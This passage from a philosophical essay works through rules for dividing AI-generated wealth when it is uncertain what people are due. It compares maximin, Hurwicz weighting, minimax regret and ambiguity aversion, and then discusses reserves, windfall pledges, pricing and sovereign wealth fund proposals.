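Equal shares have a lower expected total shortfall than the worst-injustice rule's division at every probability of the contribution view up to 0.68, which covers the whole permitted range. Even a divider who ranked one option above another only if it did better at every permitted probability could therefore reject the worst-injustice rule's division on this measure. The same divider couldn't choose between equal shares and the contribution shares, because their ranking reverses within that range, at about 0.49.

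Without any probabilities, the choice depends on the last column of the table. Equal shares still do slightly better than the worst-injustice rule's division, and the contribution shares do much worse than either. The 40/25/35 compromise keeps the total down to 30 on every view, which is better than all four divisions.

### Hurwicz's weights and minimax regret

The cautious rule ignores how well a division could do under more favourable probabilities. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting the worst and best values instead. For injustice, his formula is

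α × (highest expected injustice) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected injustice),

where α is a number from zero to one that expresses caution. At α = 1 this is the cautious rule. At α = 0.6, equal shares score 23.6, 45.8/25/29.2 scores 24.2, the worst-injustice rule's division 29.6 and the contribution shares 30.9. Equal shares beat 45.8/25/29.2 whenever α is below about 0.66, because they do so well if contribution turns out to be improbable.

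Hurwicz's formula allows for degrees of caution, but the evidence about fairness doesn't help the divider choose α. The divider has to make up a value, after declining to make up a probability. Someone who wants equal shares could argue for an α of 0.6, and someone who wants more for Ada could argue for 0.8.

Minimax regret chooses the division whose largest regret across the views is smallest, and it needs neither a probability nor an α. A division's regret on a given view is its injustice minus the lowest injustice that any available division has on that view. In our example, each view's fair division is available, so the lowest injustice on every view is zero. Regret therefore equals injustice, and minimax regret gives the same result as minimising the largest injustice.

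Minimising the largest total shortfall and minimising the maximum regret can lead to different divisions when no available division would be fair. Suppose again that only 20 units can reach Chloe. If need is the right standard, the total shortfall is at least 40 whatever the divider does. Minimising the largest total shortfall then permits any division that gives Chloe her 20 units and Ben and Ada at least 30 each, so Ada can get at most 50. Minimax regret does not count the 40 units that nobody could have delivered. It gives Ada 58.3, and one of its best divisions gives Ben 21.7 and Chloe 20. Leaving out those 40 units seems reasonable if Chloe's unavoidable shortfall is bad luck, but less so if someone could have built the missing service in her village.

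### Two kinds of priority

The table suggests that a lack of probabilities, the first of Rawls's conditions for maximin, isn't enough to justify the worst-injustice rule. Even when the divider knows no probabilities, the rule's division is best only if the divider measures injustice by the largest individual shortfall rather than the total shortfall.

| Division | Highest expected total shortfall | Highest expected value of the largest individual shortfall |
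|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| Worst-injustice rule: 48.9/12.2/38.9 | 29.8 | 21.1 |
| Contribution: 70/20/10 | 38.7 | 29.3 |

Both columns use the same range of probabilities and the same degree of caution. They differ only in how they measure injustice, and this difference reverses the ranking of equal shares and the worst-injustice rule's division. Poorly grounded probabilities are a reason to be cautious about which view of fairness is correct. Giving priority to the individual who is treated worst needs a separate argument, such as the argument from complaints.

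The founder gets nearly $20 trillion more if the divider minimises the largest individual shortfall rather than the largest total shortfall. Suppose again that the founder is due either $40 trillion or the same $10,000 as everyone else, and that the divider has no idea how likely either view is. Minimising the largest total shortfall gives the founder $20 trillion and everyone else $7,500, because the total shortfall is then $20 trillion whichever view is right. Minimising the largest individual shortfall gives the founder almost all of the $40 trillion. The first $20 trillion is due to caution about the two views, and the rest is due to priority for the most wronged individual.

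In practice, the divider can at least be confident that the founder's view is less than 50% likely to be right. On the total measure, that is enough for the cautious rule to give the founder $10,000, like everyone else.

Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, formally separate the two questions by applying Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula to people instead of possibilities. Each person's income gets a weight, and society evaluates a distribution using the least favourable weights in a permitted set. If the set contains every possible weighting, the least favourable one puts all the weight on the poorest person, and the result is Rawls's maximin. If it contains only equal weights, the result is the average income. For two people, a set that keeps each weight between one third and two thirds gives the poorer person some but not absolute priority.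 The same method could apply to shortfalls, so a divider can decide how much priority to give the most wronged person without deciding how cautious to be about the views.

Mongin and Pivato then ask how to apply maximin when incomes are uncertain but the probabilities are known. In their example, a bad state of the world has a probability of 0.3. Negative numbers are losses.

| | Person 1, bad state | Person 1, good state | Person 2, either state |
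|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Policy B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

One method is to work out each person's expected income and then compare options by the lowest. Under A both people expect 2.5, while under B the second person expects only 2, so A is better. The other method is to find the poorest person's income in each state and then average those incomes. That gives 1.45 for A and 1.7 for B, so B is better. Mongin and Pivato conclude that both methods capture something egalitarians care about, and recommend a weighted mixture.

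Mongin and Pivato also consider looking only for the lowest number in the table, which is −1 for A and 1 for B. They call this too crude when probabilities are available, because we shouldn't judge someone's misfortune in one state without considering how the same person does in other states and how everybody else does in that state. The worst-injustice rule also judges each shortfall in isolation, with views of fairness in place of states. If the three views are equally likely, Ben's expected shortfall under the rule's division is 15.6 units, more than twice Ada's or Chloe's 7.0, because he is short on every view. This doesn't affect the rule's result, since no single one of his shortfalls is larger than theirs. Mongin and Pivato's objection is somewhat weaker when the probabilities are unknown, but Ben is short whatever the probabilities are.

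### Caution on behalf of others

In *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*, Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) ask how cautious someone should be about ambiguity when deciding for others. Their opening example is the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when the British government had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion on drugs and vaccines for the whole population without knowing how dangerous the virus would be.

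Rowe and Voorhoeve describe an egalitarian who wants people to have good prospects and good lives, and wants both to be distributed equally. They add that it is permissible, though not obligatory, to treat ambiguity as a burden that makes a person's prospects worse. In an example from Voorhoeve (2021), *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, two patients will each have a lifetime wellbeing of 80 if a treatment cures them and 30 if it doesn't. An established treatment has a 50% chance of success, so each patient's expected wellbeing is 55. A new one has a chance somewhere between 20% and 80%, so the expected wellbeing lies between 40 and 70. With Hurwicz's formula and a weight of 0.6 on the worst value, the new treatment is worth 52, and the three-unit difference from the established treatment is the burden of ambiguity.

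Voorhoeve defends this caution by arguing that rationality doesn't require people to invent precise probabilities that their evidence doesn't support. Without precise probabilities, an option has a range of expected values rather than one, and Voorhoeve argues that it is reasonable to give the lower values in that range more weight.

Caution and equality often support the same choice, because taking from those who would gain in an uncertain future and giving to those who would lose makes everyone's prospects less uncertain. But they can conflict. Suppose a doctor can give two patients a new treatment that will either cure both or fail both. The patients are sure to end up equal, but the doctor doesn't know how likely the bad outcome is. If the treatment will instead cure exactly one of them, and nobody knows which, each patient faces the same ambiguity as before, but the doctor knows exactly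 how good the overall result will be. Rowe and Voorhoeve leave open which treatment is better.

Dividing the gains from AI can involve the same combination. Under a 40/25/35 split, the total shortfall is the same whether contribution or need is the right standard, but Ada doesn't know whether she will be 30 units short or not short at all.

Unlike Voorhoeve's patients, who don't know whether they will be healthy, Chloe knows that she will get 35 units and what she can buy with them. She is unsure only whether she was due more. This ambiguity doesn't make her life worse unless it is bad for people not to know whether they have been treated justly. The first two steps of Voorhoeve's argument are about evidence, so they still apply fully to the divider, but the third needs a different basis. The most plausible one is that a divider should try to avoid being responsible for a large injustice,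 rather than that ambiguity harms the recipients.

Voorhoeve gives another reason for modest caution in public decisions. In experiments, many people dislike ambiguity, many are neutral and few seek it out, so a government that doesn't know its citizens' individual attitudes can adopt a mild aversion to ambiguity as a compromise. This compromise is reasonable in medicine, where patients mostly want the same outcome. It helps less with dividing a fixed sum, because Ada and Chloe disagree about who should get the money and would still disagree if they were equally cautious.

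### Bradley's trilemma

Bradley shows that caution about ambiguity is surprisingly hard to combine with impartiality and concern for individuals. He imagines an observer who ranks policies by how well off people would be, and who accepts three conditions:

- If two people swap places, the outcome is equally good.
- If one policy's outcome is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, the policy is at least as good.
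- If two policies have equivalent patterns of inequality and one of them is better for everyone, it is the better policy.

Suppose a benefit will go to either Jocelyn or Kit. One policy uses a draw from the known urn to decide, with black for Jocelyn and white for Kit. The other uses a draw from the unknown urn in the same way. Under either policy, exactly one person gets the benefit, so by the first two conditions the policies are equally good. But if ambiguity makes a person's prospects worse, the known urn is better for both Jocelyn and Kit, so by the third condition the policy that uses it is better, which is a contradiction. Bradley proves that the three conditions rule out ambiguity aversion, both in judging what is good for individuals and in judging what is good overall.

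The observer must give something up. Followers of ordinary expected utility theory will give up the aversion to ambiguity. They can still explain Ellsberg's bets by treating a known chance as good in itself and counting it as part of the outcome. The main theories of ambiguity, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's, depend on the second condition, so their followers must give up either the third condition or the assumption that the observer can rank every pair of policies. Bradley doesn't choose between these options.

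The cautious expected-injustice rule gives up the third condition. It applies caution to the injustice of the whole division, so with an impartial measure it ranks the two urns equally, even if Jocelyn and Kit would both prefer the known one. This seems acceptable if the reason for caution is to avoid causing a large injustice, because one person will miss out in either case. Someone who thinks that a division must be justifiable to each person separately will find it harder to accept, because Jocelyn and Kit could both ask for the known urn and the divider would have no reason to agree.

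### The sure-thing principle

Ellsberg used his urn examples to challenge the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, especially the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. So if you would choose the first option knowing that the event won't happen, you should also choose it when you don't know whether the event will happen.

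The cautious rule violates this principle, as a comparison of two policies can show, using the same range of 0.2 to 0.6 for the contribution view. The first policy has an injustice of 30 if contribution is the right standard and none if need is. The second has none if contribution is right and 40 if need is. Both have the same injustice on the equality view.

| Injustice of both policies if equality is right | First policy, highest expected injustice | Second policy, highest expected injustice |
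|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 16 |
| 40 | 26 | 32 |

The rule recommends the second policy in the top row and the first policy in the bottom row, even though the only change between the rows affects both policies equally.

A defender can explain the reversal by pointing out that when contribution becomes less probable, need and equality both become more probable. In the bottom row, the second policy does badly on both of these views, so underestimating their probability would be a serious mistake. The first policy is less exposed to this error because it spreads its injustice across the views. The shared result therefore matters because it changes which error in the probabilities would do the most harm. Savage's followers will answer that the divider should make up their mind about the probabilities. Voorhoeve thinks that no theory can satisfy all the attractive principles of rational choice,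 and that people can reasonably disagree about which to give up.

### Drawing twice

In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2020) objects that Rowe and Voorhoeve's caution can lead to a worse choice for the person it is meant to protect. In one example, a patient, Ann, needs two doses, and her doctor can choose a familiar medicine or an untested one for each. Jabarian represents each dose as a draw from an urn, with the ball put back afterwards, and Ann recovers if the two balls match.

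With two draws from the known urn, she has a 50% chance. If the unknown urn has a proportion p of red balls, two draws from it match with a probability of

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is a half when p is a half and higher otherwise. With 80 red balls it is 68%. Two draws from the unknown urn are therefore never worse than two from the known urn, and they are usually better. Yet a doctor who thinks only about the next dose, and always avoids ambiguity, will use the known urn twice. A doctor who thinks ahead but still dislikes ambiguity at the second dose will use the unknown urn first and the known urn second, which also leaves Ann with a 50% chance.

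The example is a good objection to simply preferring known chances. It is a weaker objection to the cautious rule if the doctor applies that rule to the whole course of treatment. The probability that two draws from the unknown urn match is at least a half, so the rule ranks that plan at least as high as any other.

The problem then moves to the second dose. Suppose the unknown urn holds between 20 and 80 red balls and the first draw is red. If the doctor still considers every ratio in that range possible, another draw from the same urn will match with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, while a draw from the known urn will match with a probability of 0.5. A doctor who applies the cautious rule again will now switch to the known urn, abandoning a plan that, when the treatment began, was at least as good as every alternative and better for every ratio except an even one. Economists call this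 time inconsistency. Bradley mentions a related complaint, that people who avoid ambiguity sometimes refuse free information.

The best reply is to choose a complete plan at the start and keep to it. The doctor has good reason to do so, because the plan already allowed for both possible colours of the first ball, red and black. The reply works less well when someone else will make the second choice. A government that divides the gains from AI this year can't stop its successor from reapplying the cautious rule and changing course.

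Jabarian also asks what entitles a planner to be cautious on Ann's behalf if she would gladly take the chance herself. The question is hard to answer in her case because she bears all the risk. When people share a fixed sum, however, a bolder choice for one person uses up units that another may be due. Ada may be willing to bet everything on the contribution view, but if that view is wrong, Ben and Chloe get too little.

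## When the division affects the size of the gains or can be revised

So far the divider has had exactly 100 units and has handed them all out at once. Neither assumption fits AI well. Taxes and prices affect how much companies build and how many people use AI, and a government can pay out part of the gains now and decide about the rest later.

### More for everyone, but less equally

Suppose the divider can either split 100 units equally among Ada, Ben and Chloe or promise Ada a larger share. With the promise, Ada builds a better system that raises the total to 150 units, of which she gets 70 and Ben and Chloe get 40 each. All three then get more than the 33⅓ units they would get from the equal split.

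Whether the rules recommend the larger total depends on whether a due share is a fixed amount or a fraction of the total. The contribution view gives Ada 70 out of 100, which could mean that she is due 70 units or 70% of whatever there is. Rabinowicz doesn't have to choose, because his shares are fractions of a cake of fixed size with nothing left over. The table assumes that the three views are equally likely.

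| What people are due | Equal split of 100: largest shortfall | Equal split of 100: average total shortfall | 70/40/40: largest shortfall | 70/40/40: average total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts, such as 70 units for Ada | 36.7 | 21.1 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Fractions of the actual total | 36.7 | 21.1 | 50 | 36.7 |
| Fractions of the largest possible total, 150 | 71.7 | 63.3 | 50 | 36.7 |

If due shares are amounts, both rules recommend the larger total. If they are fractions of the actual total, both recommend the equal split of 100, because with the larger total Chloe would be due 60% of 150, or 90 units, on the need view and would get only 40. If they are fractions of the largest possible total, both rules recommend the larger total again, because the 50 units that Ada would not produce under the equal split count as missing.

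Measuring shortfalls against fractions of the actual total makes them grow with the total, even when the proportions stay the same. The average total shortfall is 21.1 units if people split 100 equally and 31.7 if they split 150 equally. Both rules would therefore make the absurd recommendation to have no gains at all, since there are no shortfalls when there is nothing to share. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* describes a similar effect for inequality. Many people think it better for some to be at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 than for them to be at 20 and 10, even though the gap is 1,000 instead of 10.

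Measuring shortfalls as percentages of the actual total removes this effect, but then neither rule ranks 150 units split equally above 100 split equally. The rules also give different answers to the original choice. The largest shortfall is smaller with 70/40/40 (33.3% against 36.7%), but the average total shortfall is smaller with the equal split (21.1% against 24.4%).

Some claims are more naturally claims to an amount, and others to a fraction. Treating Chloe's illness costs the same however rich Ada becomes, so a claim based on need is usually to an amount. Someone who thinks Chloe should have as much as Ada is asking for a fraction. A claim based on contribution could be either, since Ada might be due 70% of the product or only what her work added to it.

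When a claim is to a fraction of the gains, I think we should measure it against the largest possible total, but people will dispute what is possible. If Ada could build the better system for 50 units but refuses to, an egalitarian will say that 50 each was possible and that her refusal doesn't entitle her to more. But if she needs the extra 20 units to pay for equipment, 50 each was not possible.

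### The levelling-down objection

Egalitarians face a well-known problem of the same kind, called the levelling-down objection. Many of them believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, explains why this belief seems implausible. Suppose that some people have good eyesight and others can see only a little. The belief implies that taking away everybody's sight would be an improvement in one respect, because it would make them equal.

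Moderate egalitarians reply that universal blindness would still be worse all things considered, because it would harm some people and help nobody. Parfit doesn't think this reply is enough, since a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. But he doesn't think the objection is decisive either, because it isn't absurd to think that universal blindness would be better in one respect.

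The moderate reply works only for someone who values other things besides equality. A divider whose only aim is to minimise injustice has nothing to weigh against it. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) discusses a variant of the objection that fits this case better: egalitarians must sometimes tell people to reduce inequality even when this makes no one better off. The article describes the usual answer, weighing equality against other goods, as inadequate.

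Both rules avoid levelling down if they count only shortfalls and treat due shares as amounts or as fractions of the largest possible total. What people are due then doesn't depend on which option the divider chooses, so giving everyone more can't increase anybody's shortfall. Counting surpluses too brings levelling down back, even when due shares are amounts. Shortfalls and surpluses together average 42.2 units for the equal split of 100 and 63.3 for 70/40/40, which gives everyone more.

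Parfit's own alternative is the priority view, on which we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are. He compares the worse off to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, whether or not anyone else is lower down. On this view, blinding the sighted would not make things better in any way. A divider can apply a similar idea by treating each due share as an amount and giving more weight to larger shortfalls from it.

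### Paying the minimum and holding the rest

For now, the divider could pay out only the 40 units that go to the same person under every view (10 for Ada, 20 for Ben and 10 for Chloe) and hold the other 60 until more is known. Those 60 units are exactly enough to complete any row of the table. If contribution turns out to be right, Ada gets all 60, and if need does, Ben gets 10 and Chloe gets 50.

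Suppose that a year of study will raise one view's probability to 0.8 and lower the other two to 0.1 each, and that each view is equally likely to come out ahead. A divider who adds up shortfalls will then choose the leading view's division. The expected total shortfall is 21.1 units if the divider splits everything equally today, and an average of 8.2 units if the divider waits for the study.

The worst-injustice rule ignores probabilities, so such a study has no value under it unless it rules out a view completely. The first payment is even slightly harmful under this rule, because guaranteeing Ben his 20 units raises the largest possible shortfall.

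Waiting also does harm. While the 60 units are in reserve, people are 60 units short in total whichever view is right. If going without a unit for a year is a fifth as bad as never getting it, the delay is as bad as a permanent shortfall of 12 units, slightly less than the 12.9 that the study saves. If it is a quarter as bad, the equivalent shortfall is 15 units and the divider shouldn't wait. A year's delay may hardly matter to Ada, but medicine that reaches Chloe a year late may be useless. The divider could therefore raise Chloe's first payment to 20 and hold only 50. This would leave Ada 10 units short if contribution turned out to be right, but would not add to anyone's shortfall on the other two views.

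Investing the reserve could make waiting more attractive. Schnidman and Korinek, in *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, find that using transformative AI for research and investment before consumption can increase growth and welfare. But the reserve could also lose value. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American share prices were historically high relative to earnings in August. If the reserve consisted of AI shares and they lost half their value, Ada would end up 30 units short even if everyone agreed that contribution was the right basis for dividing the gains.

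Whoever holds the reserve may never pay it out. If an outsider keeps it, the total shortfall is 60 units on every view. A 25% chance of this cancels the benefit of the study even if the delay does no harm. If Ada's company holds the reserve and keeps it, the final division is 70/20/10, the same as under the contribution view. Chloe would then have to win 50 units from a company that already had them and could use them to influence the decision.

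In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning say they think this kind of risk is serious. By the time governments need to redistribute the gains, the people who control AI may be powerful enough to avoid taxes, and citizens whose work has lost its value may be too weak to insist on redistribution. Huang and Manning therefore want to spread skills, computing power and capital before advanced AI arrives.

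The divider can reduce the risk by deciding in advance what happens if there is no agreement by a certain date. For example, Ada could then receive 23⅓ units from the reserve, Ben 13⅓ and Chloe 23⅓, which would complete an equal split. The holder would gain nothing by stalling, but anyone who expected an agreement to leave them with less than an equal share would still gain by it.

### Agreements that depend on not knowing

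Waiting can also make agreement harder. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes, but not afterwards. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements about AI gains are like this and can only be made early.

In the essay's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, after which the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a power, so that its utility is log₁₀ of what it controls. The gamble then has an expected utility of

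½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = 2,

which is also the utility of having 100 units for certain. An agreement to split the resources equally would guarantee each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

The potential gain from an agreement is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power has received just enough to give up its gamble. This is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 if one side has a 90% chance of winning and 879 if it has a 99% chance. New information could move the odds back towards even and increase the gain, but an equal move the other way would reduce it by more, so both powers should expect the gain to shrink on average as they learn more.

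This result depends mostly on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A power that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and turn down a guaranteed 5,000. Governments may be less cautious than Forethought assumes, especially if their leaders care mostly about coming first.

Such an agreement would also be difficult to keep, because a power that pulled far enough ahead could gain by breaking it. Forethought considers mutual monitoring, AI systems that would enforce the terms even against their own builders, and a joint enforcement body. The powers could also make a shorter agreement. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. But a side that has grown stronger by the time of the review can demand better terms, so both sides may race to get ahead before then.

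People can also sign away too much too soon. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people commit only a limited share of their future resources, perhaps 10%, and cancelling agreements that were clearly unwise at the time.

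An agreement that both powers prefer may still be unjust. Neither power has to show that it is due half, and most of the world's people live in other countries and have no say. The agreement could leave those people with nothing even if they are due a share, although a single winner might do the same.

Forethought's argument is that agreeing to share is easier while nobody knows who will control the gains. The case for a reserve concerns ignorance about what is fair, and choosing fair shares is easier once people know more about that. The powers could therefore commit now to putting part of any future gains into a common fund, and decide later how to divide it.

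### Pledges and lower prices

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues apply this idea to companies, proposing that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. Such promises are cheap to make early. A firm with a 1% chance of earning $10 trillion gives up only $10 billion on average by pledging a tenth of it, but would owe $1 trillion if it did earn that much.

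Since the pledge is voluntary, even a follower of Nozick could accept it, at least if the shareholders agreed. The largest shortfall would therefore probably fall on someone outside the firm, such as a hungry family that got nothing because no firm's profits were large enough to trigger the clause. A divider who adds up shortfalls should consider a 10% pledge large enough if the probability that outsiders are due more than 10% is below a half. This assumes that the firm will pay, which Huang and Manning doubt.

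Schnidman and Korinek find that a company can do more good by lowering its prices than by making large profits. Suppose an AI service costs nothing to run and 200 people value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. If it is free, they gain $10,000 in total. If the company charges everyone the most profitable price, $50, it earns $5,000 from the 100 people who buy. They gain $2,500 after paying, and the remaining $2,500 is lost because the other 100 people go without.

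Lower prices mainly help people who have a use for the service and can pay for it. Suppose the hundred people who value it least are also the poorest. The service could be free, or it could cost $50, with all the profits going to the poorer half at $50 each. On the need view, each person in the poorer half is due $60 and each person in the richer half $40. On a market view, people are due whatever they would gain from the free service.

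| | Total shortfall if need is right | Total shortfall if the market view is right | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free service | $3,500 | $0 | $60 |
| $50 price, profits to the poorer half | $2,600 | $5,000 | $50 |

The worst-injustice rule recommends charging, because a free service is worth nothing to someone who can't use it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people lack internet access. The expected-injustice rule recommends the free service unless the need view has a probability above about 0.85. Schnidman and Korinek also suggest charging less in poor countries. If only the richer half paid the $50, the company would still earn $5,000 and the poorer half could use the service too, so nothing would be lost.

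### Payments or ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare four ways a government could support people if they can no longer earn a living by working. It could pay everyone cash (universal basic income), provide free services that cover basic needs, give people shares of their own (universal basic capital), or own the shares itself through a sovereign wealth fund and distribute the dividends. Trammell and Ho see the main difference as how much control citizens get over the capital. Cash payments give citizens the least control, a fund gives them more, and owning shares gives them more still. At the extreme, each citizen could own machines and be able to shut them down, which would work like a strike.

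A cash payment of $10,000 and a dividend of $10,000 leave a person with the same shortfall this year, so the choice depends on which income is more likely to last. Under universal payments, the largest shortfall would be that of someone with no work or savings if the government stopped paying. Some people expect governments to stop once they no longer need workers. Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly.

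With universal ownership, the largest shortfall would be suffered by someone who had sold their shares, as most Russians sold their vouchers, or whose shares had become worthless. Restrictions on selling would prevent only the first of these. If losing an income is equally bad whatever the cause, the expected-injustice rule recommends ownership when people are less likely to lose the income from their shares than the government is to stop paying. The worst-injustice rule ranks the two plans equally if both might leave somebody with nothing.

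People could also buy shares with cash payments, so giving them shares directly needs a reason. Trammell and Ho mention that people may save too little, that a government may be able to manage investments more cheaply, and that concentrated ownership could harm everyone by giving a few people too much power. The last reason is the most relevant to injustice, because owners with enough power could later change how much of the gains everybody gets.

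### Half the stock of American AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. Fortune (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would pay every American about $1,000 a year. A commission of seven would run the fund, and the government would get votes and board seats at the companies. The bill was still a proposal in August, when the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* warned that companies or their shareholders might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

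If shortfalls are measured in money, a founder could suffer the largest one. A 50% tax would take $50 billion from a founder with $100 billion of stock, all of which was theirs on a strict property view. If all Americans are instead due equal parts of the full $14 trillion, the same tax would leave each only about $20,600 short. Under the worst-injustice rule, a single tax rate on all shareholders would therefore have to be so low that it raised less than two cents per American. Under the expected-injustice rule, with shortfalls summed across people, the tax would be 50% if the public is as likely to be due more than half as less, and zero if the strict property view is more likely than not to be right.

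A poor person abroad may well have the largest shortfall in wellbeing. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders justifies the public's stake by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". That is a reason to pay people everywhere, but the fund would pay only Americans. If the same total dividend were shared among eight billion people, each would get about $44 a year. Whether the bill is better than a smaller worldwide fund therefore depends on how likely it is that foreigners have as strong a claim as Americans.

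Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad, which would shrink the gains. Half the stock would still be worth more to the public than 5% of it at its original value, unless the companies lost more than 90% of their value. Smaller losses could still hurt workers and customers, and the owners would hold a smaller share of less valuable companies.

Other American plans are voluntary. According to the American Action Forum, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 and might donate stock to start it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants other AI companies to do the same. President Trump has discussed government stakes with the industry, but IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that nobody had published details by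 July.

A donation that shareholders approve avoids the founder's complaint, so again the largest shortfall would probably fall on someone outside the company. The payment to each person could be small. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, or about $176 per American, paid once. The donation would also give the government a financial reason to help the company grow, although the government is supposed to regulate it.

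### Making sure that nobody gets nothing

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, come closer than these proposals to applying the two rules directly to AI gains. They ask what governments should aim for if AI makes the world enormously richer. Since nobody knows who will build such AI, and most people would rather have a secure income than a small chance of a fortune, they favour something like insurance, in which the winners share some of the gains. They also argue that everyone, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, should get a share because everyone bears the risks.

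If the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would give every person $40,000 a year. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that it would then matter more whether a very rich state gave anything away than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. They recommend minimising the probability that nothing is given, rather than maximising the average amount given. They add that this is wise under moral uncertainty, because even a small chance that a claim is valid may be reason enough to satisfy it when doing so costs almost nothing.

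This aim differs from both rules because it concerns how likely the worst outcome is, not how large the shortfalls are. Suppose one plan is certain to share 5% of output among everyone, while another has a 90% chance of sharing 20% and a 10% chance of sharing nothing. The first plan is better by Bostrom and colleagues' reasoning and by the worst-injustice rule. It is also better by the expected-injustice rule if each person is due $40,000, because it leaves nobody short, while the second plan leaves everyone $4,000 short on average. But if people are due equal parts of all output, the second plan is better by the expected-injustice rule, because it leaves 82% of output unshared on average, while the first leaves 95%.
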